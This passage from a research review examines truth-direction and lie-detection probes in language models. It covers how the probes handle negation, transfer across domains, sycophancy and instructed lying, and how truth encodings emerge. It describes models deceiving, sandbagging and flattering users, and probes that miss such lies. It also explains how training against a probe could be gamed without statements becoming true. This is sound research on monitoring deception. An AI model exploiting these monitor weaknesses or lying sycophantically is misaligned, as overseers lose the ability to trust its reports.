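The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe was nearly perfect on plain city statements (F0). But when Poulis and colleagues applied the F0 probes from layers 4 to 10 to the negated statements in F1, the AUROC was close to zero, meaning that the probes ranked almost every true statement below almost every false one. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked well on both forms.

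Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations at different layers lies along each of the two directions from *Truth is Universal*. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of it and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share was declining.

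Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. Both directions exist at layer 12, so Bürger and colleagues' finding holds there. But a researcher would have found mostly association at layer 7 and something much closer to a single truth direction at layer 20.

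*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this timing plausible. It studied how Llama 3.1 8B and another model of similar size process prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models first move information about "not" to the position of the negated word. Their middle layers then build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas", for example, promotes "solid" and "liquid". Before this step, the models have matched the two nouns but have not applied the negation.

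A near-perfect score on the training task therefore doesn't identify the right layer. A trainer who rewarded high readings along the F0 direction at layer 7 of this model would have rewarded false negations.

### Larger models and the choice of layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, asked which models have a truth direction that also works on negated statements. They fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements on six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B. They succeeded on four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five in Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six in the chat version of the 70B model. Bao and colleagues concluded that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, and that the inconsistency comes from weaker models.

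They also replaced Llama 3.1 8B's trained weights with random ones. The AUROC on affirmative statements about animals then fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had relied on something the model learned in training.

Bao and colleagues set a low bar for counting a topic as a success, since any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, was enough. They also used one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so the choice of layer may explain some of that model's failures. Model size also seems to matter, because the 70B models did better at layer 33 of 80, a similar fraction of their depth.

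### The same facts in other words

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reached the opposite conclusion about negation. They trained new probes on each altered version of a dataset, so a probe tested on negated statements had also been trained on them. Negation then did not hurt performance, and they attributed the earlier failures to the trained probes rather than to the model's representations.

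The two studies measure different things, and the worked example gives a different result for each. A new probe trained on negated statements succeeds, because they separate perfectly along (2, −4), but the direction (2, 4) from affirmative statements still gets them wrong. The activations contain the truth value for both kinds of sentence, but a direction fitted to only one kind doesn't work on the other. Several probes could be enough to monitor a fixed set of sentence types, but a training target needs the shared direction because the model can change which kind of sentence it writes.

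Other alterations did reduce the information that a new probe could find. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds of probe and the model's own true-or-false judgements all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. All three scores fell as the model assigned the text lower probability. Translation lowered them more than the other changes did for a similar drop in probability.

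Larger size did not prevent the decline. Among the models compared, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope, at −1.53, and Gemma 3 4B had the shallowest, at −0.07.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording. In a separate test on exam questions, readings declined about as fast for the questions the model had answered correctly as for the whole set. However, the model had answered those questions in their original form, so it may have been unable to judge the altered versions. On the simple statements, the model's own judgements declined faster than the probes' readings (−0.64 against −0.43 for the linear probe). This looks more like a model that no longer recognises what the sentence claims than a truth direction that has moved.

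### Counting and arithmetic

In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, truth directions appeared in later layers and were weaker for tasks that need intermediate results than for simple facts. Probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect by the early or middle layers. For arithmetic and for F4 and F5, the truth value became readable in much later layers. At layer 12, for example, a probe for single operations had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

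Counting over two cities (F3) behaves like a simple fact, probably because the model can check each city separately. Adding a third city lowered the AUROC of a probe trained on the task itself from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference, so the need to keep a count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

Probes trained on easier versions of a task also did poorly on harder ones. An F3 probe reached only 0.57 on F4, where a probe trained on F4 reached 0.82. In arithmetic, probes trained on problems with one operation did much worse on problems with two, and probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. The wrong answers in the arithmetic datasets are at most 10 away from the right ones, so a rough estimate is often not enough to spot them.

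The failure on F4 could still be due to a lack of ability. Poulis and colleagues argue that it can't be, because a probe trained on F4 finds the truth value, but that probe's score of 0.82 is well short of the near-perfect scores on simple facts. The model may have only an estimate of the count, which a probe trained on F4 can detect even though a probe for definite truths can't. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions, so the failure could mean either that the truth direction is missing or that the models don't have the answer. The harder tasks also use longer sentences, which is another possible cause.

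### Asking the model to judge

The experiments so far mostly presented statements on their own. Poulis and colleagues also placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the simple facts F0 to F2, the truth directions found with this added text were almost at right angles to those found without it. A probe fitted to bare statements could lose much of its accuracy at some layers when the question was added.

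The question also made truth directions more similar across tasks. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city facts without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe for two operations transferred weakly to the city facts without the question but reached 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts. Neither a nonsense sentence of the same length nor an instruction to read the statement had the same effect on transfer, so the extra words alone don't explain the improvement.

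Removing the word "Answer" while keeping the question brought the directions back close to those for bare statements, so the effect depends on reading the activation at a point where the model is about to reply. Marks and Tegmark found by patching that activations at such a point already encode the reply. The probe may therefore be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than a stored judgement of the statement. That answer would have to be encoded fairly abstractly, because directions from prompts that ask for "True" or "False" closely matched those from prompts that ask for "Yes" or "No".

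In conversations, results also depend on where the activations are read. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the transfer considerably. A trainer could do the same, but would then be rewarding activations at a phrase that users never see, and would have to check that the model's ordinary answers change along with those activations.

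### A missing concept, a late one or an unfinished answer

Whether a truth direction fails on negated sentences depends mostly on which layer it is read from. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction that reverses on negated sentences appears first, and one that works for both affirmative and negated sentences appears later, in the middle layers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly from the activations of six base models and their further-trained versions. Llama 2 7B is the best candidate for a model that lacks a concept of truth covering negation, since Bao and colleagues found no transfer to negated sentences on any topic. But they read only one layer, where true and false statements separated clearly only for Spanish vocabulary.

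With counting and multi-step arithmetic, the problem seems to be more that the model hasn't finished working out the answer. It has to do so by the final full stop, without writing down intermediate steps, and a probe can't detect whether a statement is true if the model hasn't worked that out. The same applies to facts the model hasn't learned. Vicidomini's direction had an AUROC of 0.94 on common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete correctly, and 0.79 on more obscure facts, of which it could complete only 32%. Vicidomini recommends checking that a model can do a task before studying how it represents the answers. Few studies of truth directions on harder questions have done this.

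A model can also have the right information and fail to use it. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. The models completed 92% to 97% of the plain prompts correctly but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, with errors like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet adding "not" shifted the odds towards the correct answer in at least 95% of pairs. The errors came from later layers, where some components promote words merely associated with the negated word. Stopping the later layers from drawing on earlier words raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%.

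Further training can repair this kind of failure. Laubrock found that several of the base models judged negated statements poorly, even though probes could read the truth from their activations. Training the models as assistants corrected their answers. To locate the change, Laubrock swapped activations between versions of the models. From the middle layers on, the change was in the positions after the statement, where the model uses the statement to produce an answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested.

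Feedback on answers can thus connect them to information about truth that the model already has, without anyone fitting a probe, but it can also connect them to information that only resembles it. In another experiment, Laubrock trained a model to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to its training data. The model's judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages, which matched the results of a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the base model.

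## Different kinds of truth and different kinds of lie

A direction that works on negated statements may still fail on a new subject, or when a model has a new reason for saying something false. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes for different tasks point in nearly unrelated directions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had found that a probe can work on unfamiliar tasks if it is trained on enough datasets. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that these results are compatible because a model's activations contain some directions that work for nearly every kind of truth, some that work for only one kind, and many in between.

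Which side of the dispute is right determines how much a single training reward can cover. If a direction separates true from false statements about geography but gives the same reading for candid and flattering answers, rewarding it will not reduce flattery.

### Seven tasks or forty-one datasets

Azizian and colleagues used seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. A chat model (Qwen 2.5 7B in most of the analysis) answered each question, and another model marked the answer right or wrong. The researchers then used probes to separate right answers from wrong ones based on the activation at the end of the answer. The probes transferred well between similar sets, such as two collections of trivia questions, but badly between biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while the two trivia probes had a cosine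 above 0.7. When the researchers forced each probe to use as few of the activation's 3,584 coordinates as possible, most pairs shared less than 15% of their coordinates.

More varied training data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues also took six separate probes, one per task, and used labelled examples from the seventh task to find the best way to combine them. The best combination still did worse than the seventh task's own probe, so the direction for that task could not be fully built from the other six. On an unfamiliar task, the most reliable method they tried recognised only 24% of correct answers when it was made strict enough to accept fewer than 30% of wrong ones.

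Liu and colleagues trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on eight others, which came from three tasks missing from the training data: short-answer questions, summarization and sentence completion. For comparison, they trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It was correct on 82% of new TruthfulQA examples and on 54% of examples from the eight test datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test datasets to about 70% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Mistral 7B, another small open model. Asking Llama directly whether an answer was correct gave 65% accuracy. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples from each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

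The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they used different kinds of false answer. Liu and colleagues took most of theirs from the wrong options in multiple-choice tests or had another model write them, so the model reading them could often recognise them as false. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own mistakes. A model that gives a wrong answer often doesn't know a better one, so their probes are closer to measures of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a biology fact and a slip in arithmetic could produce different activations even in a model with a single representation of truth.

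Liu and colleagues' probe reads the outputs of many attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than a single direction in the residual stream. They selected heads that did well on individual training datasets. The probe's average accuracy of 70% is evidence of something shared, but it still misclassifies three answers in ten. Neither study tested whether its directions affect what a model writes.

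### Five kinds of true statement

Ying and colleagues built datasets that differ mainly in the kind of truth involved.

| Kind of truth | Example of a true claim | False version |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c |
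| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims for each of the first four kinds. It then made them false by inserting "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases by hand. The ethical set contains 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an older dataset, each followed by a verdict. Ying and colleagues presented the claims as an assistant's replies and averaged the activations over each reply. They fitted logistic regression probes at layer 33 of their main model, Llama 3.3 70B.

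A probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also worked on some older test scenarios in which a model lies to reach a goal, such as concealing insider trading.

Two features of the design may make the result look stronger than it is. Gemini wrote four of the five datasets, and its false claims may share a stylistic trait, though this would not explain transfer to the ethical dataset. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best among these same datasets.

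### Two lies that the probes missed

To collect examples of sycophancy, Ying and colleagues took multiple-choice questions in science, technology and medicine from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and followed these steps.

1. Ask the model a question with no other information, and treat its answer as what it believes.
2. Ask again, adding a message from an invented expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who favours a different answer.
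3. If the model switches to the expert's answer, record a sycophantic lie.
4. For comparison, have the same expert favour the model's original answer. If the model repeats that answer, record an honest reply.

The model agrees with the expert in both recorded cases, so a probe can't succeed here by detecting agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar precaution. In its training data for a sycophancy probe, 29% of the honest replies agree with a user who is right, and a probe that detected only agreement would misclassify them.

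Llama switched its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, more often when it had been less confident. Some of these switches may not be lies, since anyone unsure of an answer might reasonably defer to a professor. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.5. Results were similar when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. Neither filter rules out that the model came to believe the professor's answer.

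The other new dataset is called expectation-inverted. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. A user who gave that instruction expects a falsehood, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. Probes trained on the lies did no better on the five kinds of truth. The sycophancy probe reached 0.60 on definitions, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on all five, well below chance.

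The reversed labels explain much of the 0.28. That probe would score 0.72 if the signs of its readings were switched, so it tracked literal truth fairly well but with the labels reversed. The 0.55 is more surprising. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that tracked literal truth regardless of the prompt would score 0, and one that tracked what the user expected would score 1. A score near the middle means that the ordinary truth reading is a poor guide to either once a prompt has asked for dishonesty.

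Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lie. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that probes fitted to one domain fail elsewhere because a single domain's data don't reveal them.

### Probes that look opposed but agree

The low cosines reported by Azizian and colleagues seem to count against a general direction. Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary cosine is a poor measure of whether two probes agree. Activations in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along a hundred or so directions. Two probes may differ greatly along the remaining directions without this affecting how they classify any actual activation. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

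cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is

(1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8

and the weighted cosine is

(100 − 9) / (100 + 9) ≈ 0.83.

The two probes classify most activations the same way, even though they look almost opposed. This is because both depend mainly on the first coordinate, where nearly all the variation is.

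Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, since its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. This helps explain the strong relation, because a probe whose scores on a dataset are similar to those of a nearly perfect probe must also do well there.

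A trainer therefore can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie, since computing it requires a probe already fitted to that kind. It does weaken the argument from geometry, because nearly perpendicular probes may still agree. Azizian and colleagues have to base their case for separate truths on the transfer failures.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

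If a model had only one truth direction, removing it would make every kind of truth unreadable. Ying and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one experiment, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. This gave five directions at right angles to one another, each of which worked across all the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. They then also removed directions shared by only some domains, and trained probes on single domains using the remaining activations. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to guessing on the others.

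Models therefore contain domain-specific information even for kinds of truth whose ordinary probes transfer almost perfectly to other kinds. Ordinary probe training does not reveal this information, because a probe for empirical facts can rely on the directions that different kinds of truth share.

The other experiment removed all the linear information about one kind of truth and then retrained probes on the others. As expected, these probes failed on the erased kind, but they remained accurate on the kind they were trained on, which could not happen if all kinds depended on the same direction. Transfer between the remaining kinds still worked for some pairs and failed completely for others. This pattern suggests that some directions are shared by some kinds of truth but not others, since a single general direction plus one specific to each kind would not produce it.

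Ying and colleagues estimated the sizes of these groups by fitting a model of overlapping subspaces to the transfer and erasure results. The fit gave the most weight to subspaces shared by three to six domains, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. However, its objective penalised the total size of the subspaces, which favours shared ones. The exact groups are therefore less certain than the existence of partial overlap.

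### Which directions change the answers

To see whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B as it answered about 1,000 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

difference = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a truth direction at layer 15. An increase means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly.

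Domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These small effects multiply the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. Steering had the largest effects on questions where the correct answer was already much more likely than the wrong one, and almost none where the wrong answer was more likely, so it rarely corrected a mistake. The domain-specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

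Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the test measured factual recall, which suits directions fitted to factual statements, whereas the general direction also carries variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that the general direction may be only a sum of specific directions, useful for classifying statements but with no role of its own in producing answers.

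The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right because it tested only recall. A general honesty direction might help most when a user presses for a wrong answer or a prompt rewards lying, but Ying and colleagues did not steer the model in such cases. So far, the evidence that the model uses a direction to tell the truth is weakest for the one that works as a detector in the widest range of cases.

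### What chat training does to the directions

The weak transfer from factual truth to sycophancy comes partly from training models to be assistants. Ying and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions, using probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth. On sycophantic lies, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model, and the weighted cosine between the factual and sycophancy probes was also lower.

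The change also appeared in two Qwen models, but only when Ying and colleagues fitted the probes with much stronger regularization, which keeps a probe's weights small. This makes it less certain that the change occurs in every model family.

Directions for simple facts change much less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and found that their truth directions for plain statements were very similar. A direction fitted in the base model could also steer the chat model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to judge whether answers were correct, and the accuracy of a probe they had fitted before this training rose from about 70% to 75%. Chat training thus seems to preserve the direction that separates true from false statements while moving sycophantic answers away from it.

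Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. It is unclear which causes which. Training that rewards agreement could separate sycophantic lies from ordinary falsehoods inside the model, making it easier for the model to flatter a user without activating whatever marks an ordinary falsehood. The separation could equally be a side effect of learning to flatter. Either way, a trainer who fits a truth direction to a base model and plans to use it throughout chat training can't assume that it will keep even its limited ability to detect sycophancy, even if it still works perfectly for facts.

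Sycophancy may be more than one thing. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes led to very similar text, and a classifier could identify the correct mode from it only 57.8% of the time, but a linear probe on the activations could separate the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. This alone shows only that the activations record which mode is present. The modes could still share a direction, since statements about cities and about Spanish words are just as easy to tell apart and can still share a truth direction.

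### Probes for lying on instruction

Many lie detectors are trained on instructions to lie, without any false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests an influential version that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed in 2025. A prompt asks the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases, the model's reply is the same factual statement, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". The probe is trained to identify which instruction came before the statement. It does not use the last five tokens, so its input usually ends before the words that determine whether the statement is true.

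Since the text is identical in both conditions, such a probe can learn only the effect of the instruction, not the difference between true and false statements. Its designers hoped this effect would resemble an intention to deceive. The original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

Later results have been much less consistent. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe built the same way scored 0.984 on a test where prompts explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. It scored 0.374 on a set of known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, so it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

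In one of these cases, a probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deception when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies classified the same answer as honest.

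The wording of the training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The best single probe raised the average AUROC over ten tests from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each test raised it to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the results, which exaggerates the benefit. In a fairer trial, they wrote new examples of 16 kinds of deception, and the probe designed for each kind beat the original probe in 12 of the 16 cases.

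In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes on Llama 3.3 70B confuse honesty with obedience. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" follows the rule but is wrong. All but one of the earlier probes they tried scored below chance on such examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instructed-lying probe scored 0.170, and a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, including negated statements, scored 0.105. The one exception gave reversed readings on several other tests. Training a probe on real falsehoods, even with negated statements included, was therefore not enough to make it distinguish truth from obedience.

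In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model when it follows an instruction to lie. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to label statements "True" or "False" under a prompt demanding honesty, a prompt demanding deception and a neutral prompt. Llama's accuracy on simple affirmative statements was 97% with the honest prompt and 10% with the deceptive one. Under all three prompts, probes could predict the answer from the activation just before it.

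Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts intact and switches its answer in later layers. Their probes can't establish this. When a model obeys an order to lie, its answer is always the reverse of the truth, so a probe that predicts the answer also predicts the truth once its sign is flipped. The researchers also did not intervene on the activations to test which layers switch the answer.

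Their other method split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at any time. The honest and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt changed them sharply, mostly between layers 10 and 16 in Llama, and a few features were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction. These comparisons average over true and false statements, so the features could reveal that a model has been instructed to deceive, but they do not show which of its statements are false.

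### Does one probe for everything mean one concept?

A single probe can classify statements in every domain even if the model has no general truth direction. The existence of such a probe, which is Ying and colleagues' strongest argument for a general direction, therefore does not establish one. Suppose that activations have two coordinates. Geographical statements lie at (1, 0) if true and (−1, 0) if false, and arithmetical statements lie at (0, 1) if true and (0, −1) if false. A probe along (1, 0) classifies geography perfectly but cannot separate true arithmetic from false. A probe along (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, even though nothing inside this model connects the two kinds of truth. It would work equally well if the second coordinate recorded whether a number was even and the researcher had labelled the arithmetic examples as even or odd.

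Fitting a probe to all domains shows that the activations contain the information for each domain and that the separate directions do not interfere with each other. Finding several general directions at right angles doesn't change this conclusion. If each domain has several coordinates that carry its truth value, adding one coordinate from each domain gives a general direction, and repeating this with the remaining coordinates gives more.

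Azizian and colleagues found that, in real models, a probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as one made by adding up seven separately trained probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared two forms of sycophancy. In one, a model gives in to a false claim that it had corrected earlier. In the other, it adopts a user's opinion after first staying neutral.

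| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Fitted to opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Fitted to both, tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Fitted to both, tested on opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

The transfer scores suggest that Gemma has roughly one concept of sycophancy and that Llama does not, although the combined probe alone would make both models seem to have one. The cosine for Llama would be weak evidence by itself, but the steering results support it, since each direction affected its own form of sycophancy much more than the other. Baez and colleagues also reduced Llama's sycophancy further by adjusting the two directions independently. The lowest rate they reached for opinions without spoiling too many answers was 7%, compared with 14% using a combined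 direction.

The expectation-inverted data raise a further difficulty, because Ying and colleagues label a true reply honest when a user asks for a fact but a lie when a user asks for dishonesty. No direction that tracks literal truth can fit both labels, so the combined probe must be detecting something else. Detecting whether a statement is what the prompt called for would not separate the sycophantic answers from the honest ones, since both agree with the user, so the probe probably adds several properties together.

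Von Klinski and colleagues labelled very similar material the opposite way. They added examples with a system prompt instructing the model to answer incorrectly, but still labelled the correct answer as true. A linear probe learned these labels just as easily. It scored 1.000 on the test with the brackets, although its training topics did not include arithmetic. The activations evidently support both a general probe for literal truth and one that reverses when the user asks for lies, and the researcher's labels determine which one training produces.

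A better test of whether one kind of truth or lie belongs with the others is to leave it out entirely when fitting the probe, then test the probe on it. By this test, definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth have a good deal in common in Llama 3.3 70B, but sycophancy has little in common with any of them. For monitoring, Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on the most varied data available, and they warn that the detectors may still miss a new kind of deception.

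A combined probe is riskier as a training target than as a monitor. In the two-coordinate example, the false arithmetic statement at (0, −1) scores −1 along (1, 1). Moving it to (2, −1) changes only the geography coordinate but raises the score to +1, so training rewards the model even though the statement is still false.

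## Whose truth the direction tracks

A direction that separated true from false statements on every subject could still track any of three things: what the model represents as true, what a reliable source would write, or what a character in the text believes. All three agree on "Paris is in France." In a story told by a medieval astronomer, the narrator believes that the sun circles the earth, but a reliable source would deny it, and a well-trained model presumably represents it as false too. The model and reliable sources differ only where the model has worked out something that the textbooks get wrong.

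Whose truth the direction tracks matters for training. If it tracks what characters believe, for example, a model trained to raise the truth reading could do so by inventing a narrator who believes the claim.

### How predicting text could produce a truth direction

Pretraining never labels a statement as true, so it is not obvious why a model would separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that doing so helps the model predict text, because false statements tend to appear together. A writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

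Annotators marked events in 2,913 news articles as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events fell into the second, negative class, and two events from the same article were both negative about twice as often as chance would predict. This clustering is loose support, because an accurate report that some talks did not take place also counts as negative.

The main evidence comes from artificial data with no clues of style or topic. Each training sequence has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose half the sequences are true and there are 1,024 possible attributes. A model's loss on each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave that token, so its loss on y′ is roughly as follows.

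| What the model does | Loss on a true sequence | Loss on a false sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores whether the first statement was true | 1 bit | 11 bits |
| Uses whether the first statement was true | 0 bits | 10 bits |

A model that ignores the first statement has to give the correct attribute a probability of about one half and spread the other half over all 1,024. A model that uses it can be certain after a true statement and spread its bets evenly after a false one, which saves one bit either way. With very many attributes the average saving is

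H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is largest at ρ = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% of the sequences are true.

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer, which averages information from the tokens read so far. After training, the subject contributes the attribute that the network has memorised for it, and the attribute actually written contributes with the opposite sign. If each word has its own coordinate and every contribution has size 1, the sums are

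France, Paris: −France + France + Paris − Paris = 0

France, Rome: −France + Italy + Paris − Rome

The true statement cancels out, while the false one leaves a remainder of length 2. The network then normalizes every activation, rescaling it to a standard length. If the rest of the activation is a single component of size 1, it stays at 1 after a true statement but shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a false one. A linear probe can detect this difference. The rescaling also makes the network more confident about the next attribute after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalization, this network has no linear truth direction at the first attribute.

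The network can make this comparison only after it has memorised the facts. In an experiment where 99% of the sequences were true, it memorised them within 1,000 batches of examples, and at that stage it confidently predicted the correct attribute even in false sequences. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false statement. The direction appeared later when false sequences were rarer, but it still emerged when one sequence in a thousand was false. It did not emerge when all of them were true.

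Small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) went through the same two stages when trained on English sentences about one type of fact at a time. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with copies saved throughout training, the stages overlapped. Between training steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of test facts it could complete rose from 24% to 88%, while a truth probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.83. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalization created the separation in Pythia, and present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

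Llama 3 8B behaved as the clustering idea predicts. Two false sentences before a factual prompt made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable than two true sentences did. Adding the difference-in-means direction at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences.

### A sign of reliable text

In the artificial data, "this statement is true" and "this text is reliable" are equivalent, because no sequence deliberately mixes a correct attribute with a random one. Predicting the next attribute requires only an estimate of the text's reliability, since the first attribute is already given and its truth matters only as evidence about the next one. A direction that arose this way could therefore begin as a measure of the text's reliability. The Pythia probe was in fact trained to predict whether the surrounding statements were true. The "correct" attribute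 in the artificial data is also just the one that most often follows the subject, so an error repeated in most of the training text would count as true.

One way to test whether a probe measures a statement's truth or its reliability is to keep the statement fixed and change the text around it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed supporting and contradicting sentences, some of them negated, before a statement and found that probe readings shifted even when the context should have made no difference. A probe that measured only the statement's truth would not shift in this way, but the result does not establish that the probes measured reliability instead.

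### Looking for truth without labels

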